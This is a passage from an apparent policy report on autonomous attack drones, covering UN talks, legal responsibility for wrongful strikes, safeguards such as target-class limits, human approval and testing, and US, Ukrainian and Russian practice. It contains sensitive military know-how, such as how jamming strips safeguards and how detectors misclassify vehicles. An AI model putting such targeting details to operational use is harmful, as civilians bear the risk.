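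The chair also explained the difference between a class and a specific group of targets. A group is specific if the people planning the attack picked it out themselves, as they might with a particular formation. If they give the weapon a class and it determines which objects in that class to attack, it still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. "Military trucks on this road" is a class, while "the six trucks that left the depot at 9:40" would probably be a specific group if the drone could follow those six and no others.

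This prevents states from arguing that the talks do not cover a drone limited to a list of permitted objects, but it does not restrict what may be on the list.

In November the parties met for a review conference to decide what to do with the elements. Support for a treaty was broad. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and in October 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

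The conference ended on 21 November without agreement to do so. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. The conference's president explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

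Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, even though Ukraine has tested autonomous drones. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

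Any state can still block the result in 2028. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably not join a treaty made there. For at least two years, then, the commander in the example will be bound only by existing law and the army's own rules.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Suppose the drone on the road kills a family of evacuees in a truck. The family were not lawful targets, even though the target class was lawful. Under the December draft of the GGE on LAWS, states and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in *Box V* (2026). It is harder to say which person is responsible, and for what.

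The answer depends mostly on what the commander knew at 10:00.

- If the commander knew that the evacuees would be on the road and launched anyway, this was an unlawful attack and may be a war crime.
- If the commander had a warning of the evacuation and didn't read it, the attack probably broke the duty to take precautions. Criminal liability is less certain, because the protocol reserves its gravest category for wilful acts, though an international court has treated recklessness as enough.
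- If the scouts had done careful work and nobody could have foreseen the evacuation, the commander may have broken no rule at all. The Rendulic Rule protects a reasonable mistake.

The family could also have died in a lawful attack. If the drone had hit an ammunition truck and the explosion had killed them in the next vehicle, their deaths would be incidental harm. Whether the attack was lawful would then depend only on whether the expected harm was excessive and whether the attacker had taken precautions.

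The people who chose the class of object, set the threshold, and trained and tested the detector may also share the blame. If the developers knew that the detector mistook snow-covered farm trucks for military ones and hid this from the army, they bear much of the moral responsibility. It would be difficult to convict them of a war crime, since they did not choose where or when to attack and probably did not intend to harm anyone. A commander who knew about the fault and launched in snow would have a much weaker defence.

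The state can be responsible even if no court convicts anyone. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. There still has to be a violation, so the family in the third case might have no legal claim. Some governments make voluntary payments in such cases, but the law does not generally require them to.

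This gap in accountability exists even without autonomy. People chose the car in Kabul, and the Pentagon punished none of them. Autonomy can widen the gap because the commander can truthfully say they never decided to attack a particular truck. The ICRC's reading narrows it by treating activation as the start of the attack, which makes the commander responsible for letting the drone choose a target on that road during that hour, whichever truck it hits.

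Investigators would need to know what the commander had read, the drone's settings and the detector's output before the strike. The December draft would require states to have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations. An army could follow such a procedure honestly and still learn very little if the drone had no link and has exploded. Unless the army keeps a copy of the settings and the scouts' reports, it may be unable to tell an unforeseeable accident from a reckless launch.

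## Safeguards and how far each reduces the risk

Each safeguard reduces the risk from some of the five routes to casualties but not others. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each safeguard would help if it functioned properly, based on how it works. "Occupants" means protected persons inside a vehicle that the drone has correctly recognised.

| Safeguard | Occupants | Bystanders | Misses | False positives | Badly chosen class |
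|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Narrower target class | Much | Some | None | Some | Much |
| Human approval of each strike | Little | Some | None | Some to much | Some |
| Calling off the attack | Little | Some | None | Some | Little |
| Smaller warhead | Little | Some | Some | Little | None |
| Self-deactivation | None | None | Duds only | None | None |
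| Machine-readable emblem | Medical cases only | Near hospitals | None | Medical cases only | Medical cases only |
| Recordings | None at the time | None at the time | None at the time | None at the time | None at the time |

### Limits on area and time

A drone with an area limit attacks only inside boundaries that its users set before launch, and a time limit stops it from attacking after a fixed period. Both limits work without a link to an operator. They reduce the number of people at risk and make it easier for the commander to find out who those people are.

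The US military abandoned the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a loitering weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, partly because of the size of its search. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, reports that it could fly about 110 kilometres and then search about 160 square kilometres for anything that matched a library of approved targets. It did well in tests, but defence officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have allowed supervision, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to disrupt. Work was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017 and favours autonomous weapons, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.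 He describes how officials judged the risk but gives no measurement of it.

A smaller area makes each drone less likely to flag a civilian truck, but it doesn't reduce the share of attacks that hit civilian trucks if the mix of traffic stays the same. In the earlier example, a drone that passed 50 civilian trucks had a 64 percent chance of flagging at least one. If a smaller area cuts the number to 15, the chance falls to 26 percent. But the drone also passes fewer military trucks, so on the busier road about 51 percent of its attacks would still hit civilian ones. An army that kept launching drones until it had destroyed a fixed number of military trucks would hit as many civilian trucks as before.

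The location of the search area therefore matters more than its size. Work's best example of a safe place is the deep sea, where the US Navy used a mine called CAPTOR from 1979. It released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, and it did not respond to ships on the surface. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were. A road is less safe because civilians use it, and a petrol station is worse. In Zaporizhzhia, operators directed the drone to the station and the software selected the object there, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. The search area was small but full of civilians.

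An area limit, unlike a timer, also fails if the drone miscalculates its position. If jamming or a false satellite signal shifts the drone's estimate by 500 metres, the boundary shifts with it and may include a village.

### Narrower target classes

Changing the target class from "truck" to "tank" protects most civilian drivers, even when the commander has misjudged who is on the road. It doesn't prevent misses, and it does little to protect people standing beside a tank.

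A drone is safer if its detector can recognise many classes of object but the drone is allowed to attack very few of them. A detector that can also recognise harvesters, buses and cars is less likely to label them as tanks.

The limit is also weaker if the list of permitted targets is easy to change. If a soldier can add "truck" to the list in the field, an army under pressure may do so within minutes. A lock that requires a second person or a higher headquarters to approve changes would make this harder, but it would also slow down justified changes.

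24ur, a Slovenian news site, reports that civilians in Zaporizhzhia have hung plastic sheeting at an angle over gas tanks so that drones' software will not recognise the tanks' shape and target them. The site took its account of the attack from an Austrian newspaper's summary of the New York Times, so the report is third-hand, and it includes no evidence that the sheeting works.

Covering tanks with sheeting might work for a while, because detectors do badly on objects that look unlike their training images, but the developers could then add pictures of covered tanks. Sheeting also gives no protection from a drone that is flying to the station and has not yet selected anything, which may have been the situation on 6 July. A drone that finds no tank may select another object on its list, and if it doesn't, it still has to come down somewhere.

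### Human approval of each strike

With this safeguard, the drone sends back a picture of what it has found, and a person accepts or rejects the target. A drone that always waits for this approval is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used in this report. The person can catch false positives, as well as civilian trucks that fit a target class defined too broadly. The check can't reveal passengers under a roof, and it doesn't prevent casualties caused by the drone missing its target.

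How much human approval reduces the risk depends on how carefully the operator checks each target. On the busier road, the detector flagged 95 military trucks and 100 civilian ones. If a careful operator rejects 80 of the civilian trucks and, by mistake, 10 of the military ones, 20 of the remaining 105 attacks (19 percent) hit civilian trucks. If a careless operator rejects only 20 civilian trucks and two military ones, 80 of the remaining 173 attacks (46 percent) hit civilian trucks, only slightly below the 51 percent with no human approval.

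Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, expects most operators to be like the careless one in the example. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* he calls the reliance on human approval "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. He may be right about the pressure, but he gives no figures for how often operators give in to it, and even the careless operator spares 20 trucks.

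Training could reduce the risk. CSIS reports that soldiers can now learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That helps an army short of pilots, but someone with an hour's training may not know enough about vehicles to overrule the software, much like the Patriot officers whose skills had faded.

People also make many of these mistakes on their own. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators had made most of the errors. Human approval is therefore not a guarantee. However, the analysis provides little evidence of how many wrong targets operators rejected, since those produced no casualties to analyse.

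When jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot see the picture or reject it, and what the drone does next depends on how the army has set it.

- The drone gives up. The safeguard survives, and the army loses the strike.
- The drone continues to a target that the operator had already chosen. Some of the safeguard survives, because a person looked at that vehicle.
- The drone chooses a target itself. Nothing of the safeguard survives, and the enemy's jammer has in effect removed it.

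An army that uses the third setting can truthfully say that a person approves each strike whenever the link works, but the link may rarely work near a heavily jammed front.

With the second setting, the scene can change between the approval and the strike. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in about 36 seconds. That is long enough for somebody to climb into the truck or for a bus to pull up behind it. The approval is still based on far more recent information than a commander has before an hour-long search.

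### Calling off the attack

Designers can give the detector a list of classes to avoid, such as "person", "ambulance" and "bus", and have the drone turn away if it detects one at the target. This works without a link to an operator. The confidence threshold for these classes can be low, because a false alarm only means a missed attack.

Calling off a strike when software detects a person does not protect people hidden from the drone's sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 strikes would each hurt a protected person, that the person is visible in 40 of them, and that the software detects 90 percent of visible people in time. The drone would then call off 36 of the 100 strikes. A perfect detector would raise this only to 40, because in the other 60 the people are under canvas, behind armour or indoors.

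A drone that turned away whenever its camera showed a person would hardly ever attack a moving truck, because the driver would often be visible through the windscreen. An army that wanted a usable weapon would tell the software to ignore people inside the target. That leaves the occupants unprotected even when they are visible.

The avoidance classes are also subject to the detector's mistakes. A detector that has just labelled a bus "truck" can't be relied on to identify it as a bus. A second detector trained on different images might do so, although fog or snow could cause errors in both.

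Enemy soldiers may exploit the rule by painting red crosses on their trucks or letting civilians ride on them. Both are unlawful, but an army that had to abandon many attacks because of these tactics would be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the safeguard off.

Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted by 24ur, says a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, and he does not believe a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Turning away from a detected person doesn't require mercy, though, and software would do it every time, unlike the pilot who attacked the man with raised hands in Antonivka. Reisner's point is stronger for situations that nobody listed in advance. A pilot might see mattresses and a birdcage tied to an army truck and realise that a family was moving house, but a drone could recognise this only if its software had a class for it.

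### Smaller warheads and self-deactivation

A smaller charge mainly protects bystanders and people near where a drone comes down after a miss. With a tenth of the charge, a given blast pressure reaches about 21 percent of the original area. For fragments, the figure is about 37 percent, based on the distances in the US Army's table.

According to existing work, more accurate weapons allow smaller warheads, and accuracy has improved greatly since the Second World War, when half of the bombs the United States dropped on Germany landed more than a kilometre from their targets. A small drone already has most of this advantage. Its charge must still be large enough to wreck the target, and a charge that can wreck a truck will probably kill its driver. A smaller charge also would not limit a fire in the truck's fuel. If smaller charges disable fewer trucks, the army may send more drones, each of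 which could miss.

Self-deactivation reduces the danger from duds by cutting the power the fuse needs when a drone hits the ground without exploding or runs out of time. Unlike self-destruction, it involves no explosion.

If an army launches 1,000 drones, 10 percent become duds, and deactivation works in 95 percent of those, five live duds remain instead of 100. But experience with the CBU-105 in Yemen suggests that the success rate could be lower than 95 percent. The fault that stops a weapon from exploding may also disable its backup, as with the submunitions that never left their canister. A deactivated drone also still contains explosive, which can go off in a fire or if somebody takes the drone apart.

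### Protective emblems that a machine can read

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose supplementing the painted red cross with signals that a weapon could detect without seeing it. Most of them work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. For a hospital, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The hospital sends out a radar signal that marks it as protected.
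2. The weapon receives the signal and uses its own satellite position to work out where it came from.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position.
4. It sends a radio request to an electronic tag on the building and waits for the reply.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon must stop its attack and leave the area.

If any of these signals is missing, the weapon could refer the decision to a person. Hinck and colleagues recognise that the drone may be unable to connect to the database. Jamming is more serious than the loss of one signal because it could block the satellite position, the database and contact with the person all at once. An army could partly avoid this problem by storing a list of hospitals on the drone before launch, which needs no new equipment at the hospitals.

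Vehicles are harder to protect. Hinck and colleagues say that mobile medical units could not carry the radar signal. They suggest instead tagging every hand-held weapon, so that a weapon system treats anyone without a tag as protected. This would require every manufacturer to take part and armies to refit all existing weapons. No army has much reason to fit its soldiers' rifles with a tag that marks them as targets for enemy drones, and soldiers could take the tags off. The tags also would not help a drone distinguish an ambulance from an ammunition truck, since the medics' patients may have rifles with them.

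An emblem also protects only people entitled to carry it. This excludes evacuees and farmers, who may be most of the civilians on the road.

Ordinary emblems and shared coordinates have not always protected hospitals. Hinck and colleagues mention the attacks on hospitals in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and al-Atareb, Syria, in 2021, even though the hospitals' positions had been shared beforehand. Machine-readable emblems could prevent mistakes by an army that is trying to avoid hospitals, but their signal could also guide a deliberate attack.

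### Recordings for later investigation

A recording of an attack can help developers correct an error before the next launch and can show whether a commander was reckless, but it can't save the people in that attack. Work argues that armies must investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants, and lists possible causes that include poor testing, faulty intelligence, bad training and enemy interference. Without a recording, investigators can't tell most of these causes apart.

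Three kinds of record would be useful. The first is the settings, software version, search area and launch time, which can be kept at the base, where neither jamming nor the explosion can destroy them. The second is the pictures and scores sent during the flight, which need a data link. The third is anything stored on the drone, which the explosion usually destroys unless the drone is a dud or returns unused.

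The first kind is cheap and has no military disadvantage that an army could easily identify. It would have settled some of the uncertainty about the 2024 Ukrainian test, of which nobody had video, by showing at least whether the drones had a class for people.

Encryption limits who can read the data that survives in a drone's wreckage. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones so that Russia can't copy it. If Russia starts to do the same, investigators may learn much less from the next wreck than they did from the drones from Zaporizhzhia. An army that has good military reasons to encrypt can still keep a readable copy for its own investigators, but outsiders would need the army to be willing to share it.

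### Testing and the rule of three

All these safeguards need testing, and rare errors take a surprisingly large number of tests. Suppose a drone has a fixed chance p of making a wrongful attack in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a wrongful attack is

(1 − p)^n.

The usual question is how large p could be before such a clean run would be very unlikely. Taking "very unlikely" as 5 percent gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

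p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty such trials show only that the rate is probably below 10 percent, and 300 show that it is probably below 1 percent. To show that the rate is below one wrongful attack in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

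Public tests fall far short of this. Alblas and colleagues used 289 pictures of vehicles from Ukraine. Even if the pictures had been independent and their classifier had got them all right, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 1 percent.

Each of the 3,000 trials should be a whole simulated attack on a road with realistic civilian traffic. If testers show the detector one civilian truck at a time, they need many more trials, because a drone may pass 50 trucks on a flight. To keep the risk per flight below one in 1,000, the error rate per truck must be below about one in 50,000, and showing this takes about 150,000 sightings without an error. Unarmed drones that record what they would have attacked could supply such trials without endangering anyone, though slowly.

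An upper bound calculated from test trials is valid only if the trials are independent and representative, and both conditions are easy to break. For example, 3,000 pictures of one parked truck are much closer to one independent trial than to 3,000. Unrepresentative trials can also hide failures. A detector might make no mistakes in dry weather but cause a wrongful attack in 10 percent of trials in snow. If it snows one day in ten, the true rate is 1 percent. Testers who worked only in summer could collect 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack and report an upper bound of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate.

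Test results apply only to the software version tested, so they can't serve as proof for versions updated during a war. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies training small models that they can quickly retrain as conditions change. A retrained detector may be better on average and still have a new weakness. If developers release a version every two weeks and each version needs 3,000 trials, they must run 78,000 trials a year.

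Developers can replay old footage to each new version of the software, which is quick and catches some new faults. But old footage doesn't contain the new paint, nets and vehicles that prompted the update, and developers who keep using the same footage will gradually fit the software to it. Leaving the software unchanged also carries risk, because battlefield conditions become less like those in which it was tested. Colijn and Podar add that definitions can change too, for instance when an army starts to count a new kind of vehicle as military.

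Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns most strongly about systems that keep learning after deployment, because their certification may no longer be reliable once they meet conditions that were absent from the tests. A fixed detector that engineers replace every two weeks has a milder form of the same problem, because the engineers know when it changed.

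Armies may prefer to learn from combat. Under a US programme called Project Agincourt, competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which autonomous systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat tests drones in representative conditions, but it provides evidence about wrongful attacks only if somebody finds out what each drone hit. A count of destroyed trucks could rise just as fast if half of them were civilian.

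### Rules and practice in the United States, Ukraine and Russia

The main American rules, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They do not require a person to approve each strike or to be able to stop one. When the revised directive came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

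Several of its requirements match the safeguards above. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who takes countermeasures. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Whether a fortnightly retraining counts as such a change is a matter of judgement.

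Weapons limited to objects are exempt from the senior review mainly when they defend a base, ship or vehicle from attack under an operator's supervision. A drone sent to find and attack trucks would need the full review.

The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", a narrower category than unintended casualties. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quotes the definition from the 2012 version, which covers damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, including "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The death of a civilian driver in a lawful attack on an army fuel truck might therefore not count as one.

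On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to these rules within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews could help the rules keep up with the software, or could weaken them a little each year.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a hasty revision might shorten testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked whether adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents, so that allies would close their bases to American forces. He wrote before anyone outside the government had seen a revision. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The 90 days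 ended in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though it may have issued one without making it public.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the directive has worked. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the rules to specific weapons.

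Ukraine reportedly has a ban, but accounts of it differ in a way that matters here.

| Source | What the ban covers | A drone that selects its own trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people | Apparently allowed |
| UNITED24 Media | Fully autonomous operation; a person must verify targets in the final stage | Banned |
| HuffPost Greece | Any use of AI in the final stage of an attack | Banned |

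The last version, which HuffPost Greece takes from New Scientist, can't be literally true, because Ukraine openly buys drones whose software steers them through the final stage. The ban probably concerns the decision to attack. UNITED24 Media, which has ties to the Ukrainian government, gives the most specific version, but its article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for using autonomous weapons. Both statements could be correct if the ministry has an internal rule but no published policy.

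The tests in Crimea that Mykhailo Fedorov described are some evidence that the ban covers only attacks on people. They would comply with such a ban, but they would break the ban as UNITED24 Media describes it, unless tests are exempt.

The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the source for the 2024 test, said the government was talking with the defence industry about relaxing the rule, according to HuffPost Greece. He supplies the technology and would benefit from looser rules, so his account is better evidence that manufacturers want a change than that the government will agree to one.

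Most of what is known about Russia's practice comes from wreckage and Ukrainian officials. If the officials are right about the Zaporizhzhia drones, the operators chose a small area and a narrow class of object, but neither limit protected the people there because of the site the operators chose. With no antenna on the drones, nobody could approve the strike or call it off. Wreckage can show which equipment a drone lacked, but not what orders the operators had or whether the Russian army has rules that they ignored.

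### Whether strict limits make the weapon useless under jamming

Militaries usually object that safeguards relying on a communications link fail where drones are most needed. Jamming is heavy near the front, so requiring a person to approve each strike may leave a commander unable to strike at all. CSIS's figures also suggest that removing the need for constant control lets an army use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

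Work adds that nobody requires constant supervision of unguided weapons. A CBU-105 releases 40 submunitions that attack within seconds, so assigning a person to each would take 40 operators. He argues that if the rules made such weapons impractical, commanders might use cruder ones that kill more civilians. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues object to the idea of control itself, which they think assumes a primitive machine and a person who manages its every move. They want people to command autonomous systems much as officers normally command subordinates, by giving them a purpose and some limits, then trusting them to act.

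Jamming can defeat human approval, remote recall, live pictures, and emblems that rely on radio signals or a database, but several other safeguards need no outside signal. Even under the heaviest jamming, a drone can keep to a timer and a short target list, turn away from a person it detects, carry a small charge and deactivate itself. Its settings can also stay on file at the base. Jamming therefore doesn't justify dropping these safeguards. An area limit needs no operator, but the drone must know its own position, which jamming can disrupt.

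CSIS's figures also come from a force in which people still decide whether to attack. They show the value of software that navigates and steers, but don't measure any extra gain from letting it choose the target. A pilot can often pick a truck from a kilometre away and let terminal guidance steer the drone the rest of the way. Controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable also avoids jamming, but limits its range to the cable's length.

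The example of the 40 submunitions fits drones poorly, because a drone that searches a road for an hour needs supervision far more and allows far more time for it. Work's own account of LOCAAS shows that American officials once recognized this difference.

The comparison with a subordinate is also imperfect, because a subordinate can recognize when an order no longer makes sense. A lieutenant ordered to stop trucks on a road, for example, can recognize this on finding the road full of families. Officers trust subordinates partly for that reason, and can punish them if they abuse the trust. A detector has only its object classes and its threshold, so it can't recognize that an order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of this kind of command apply to machines only in some contexts.

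Work's warning about cruder weapons is the strongest part of the objection, but it applies only where the army could and would shell the road instead. When the target is a delivery truck 100 kilometres behind the front, the likely alternative is often no attack.

The objection still holds for some targets. Where jamming covers a wide stretch of road beyond the reach of a cable, the pilot loses the video before any truck comes into view, and no safeguard that relies on a person will work. An army that insists on approval will let military trucks through there, and some of its own soldiers may die from the shells they carry. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that Cordula Droege, the ICRC's legal director, said after the November talks that some autonomous weapons could remain legal within firm limits. On a jammed road like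 this, an army could still use drones limited to tanks for a few minutes over ground it had recently watched, but it would have to leave ordinary trucks alone until someone could see them.
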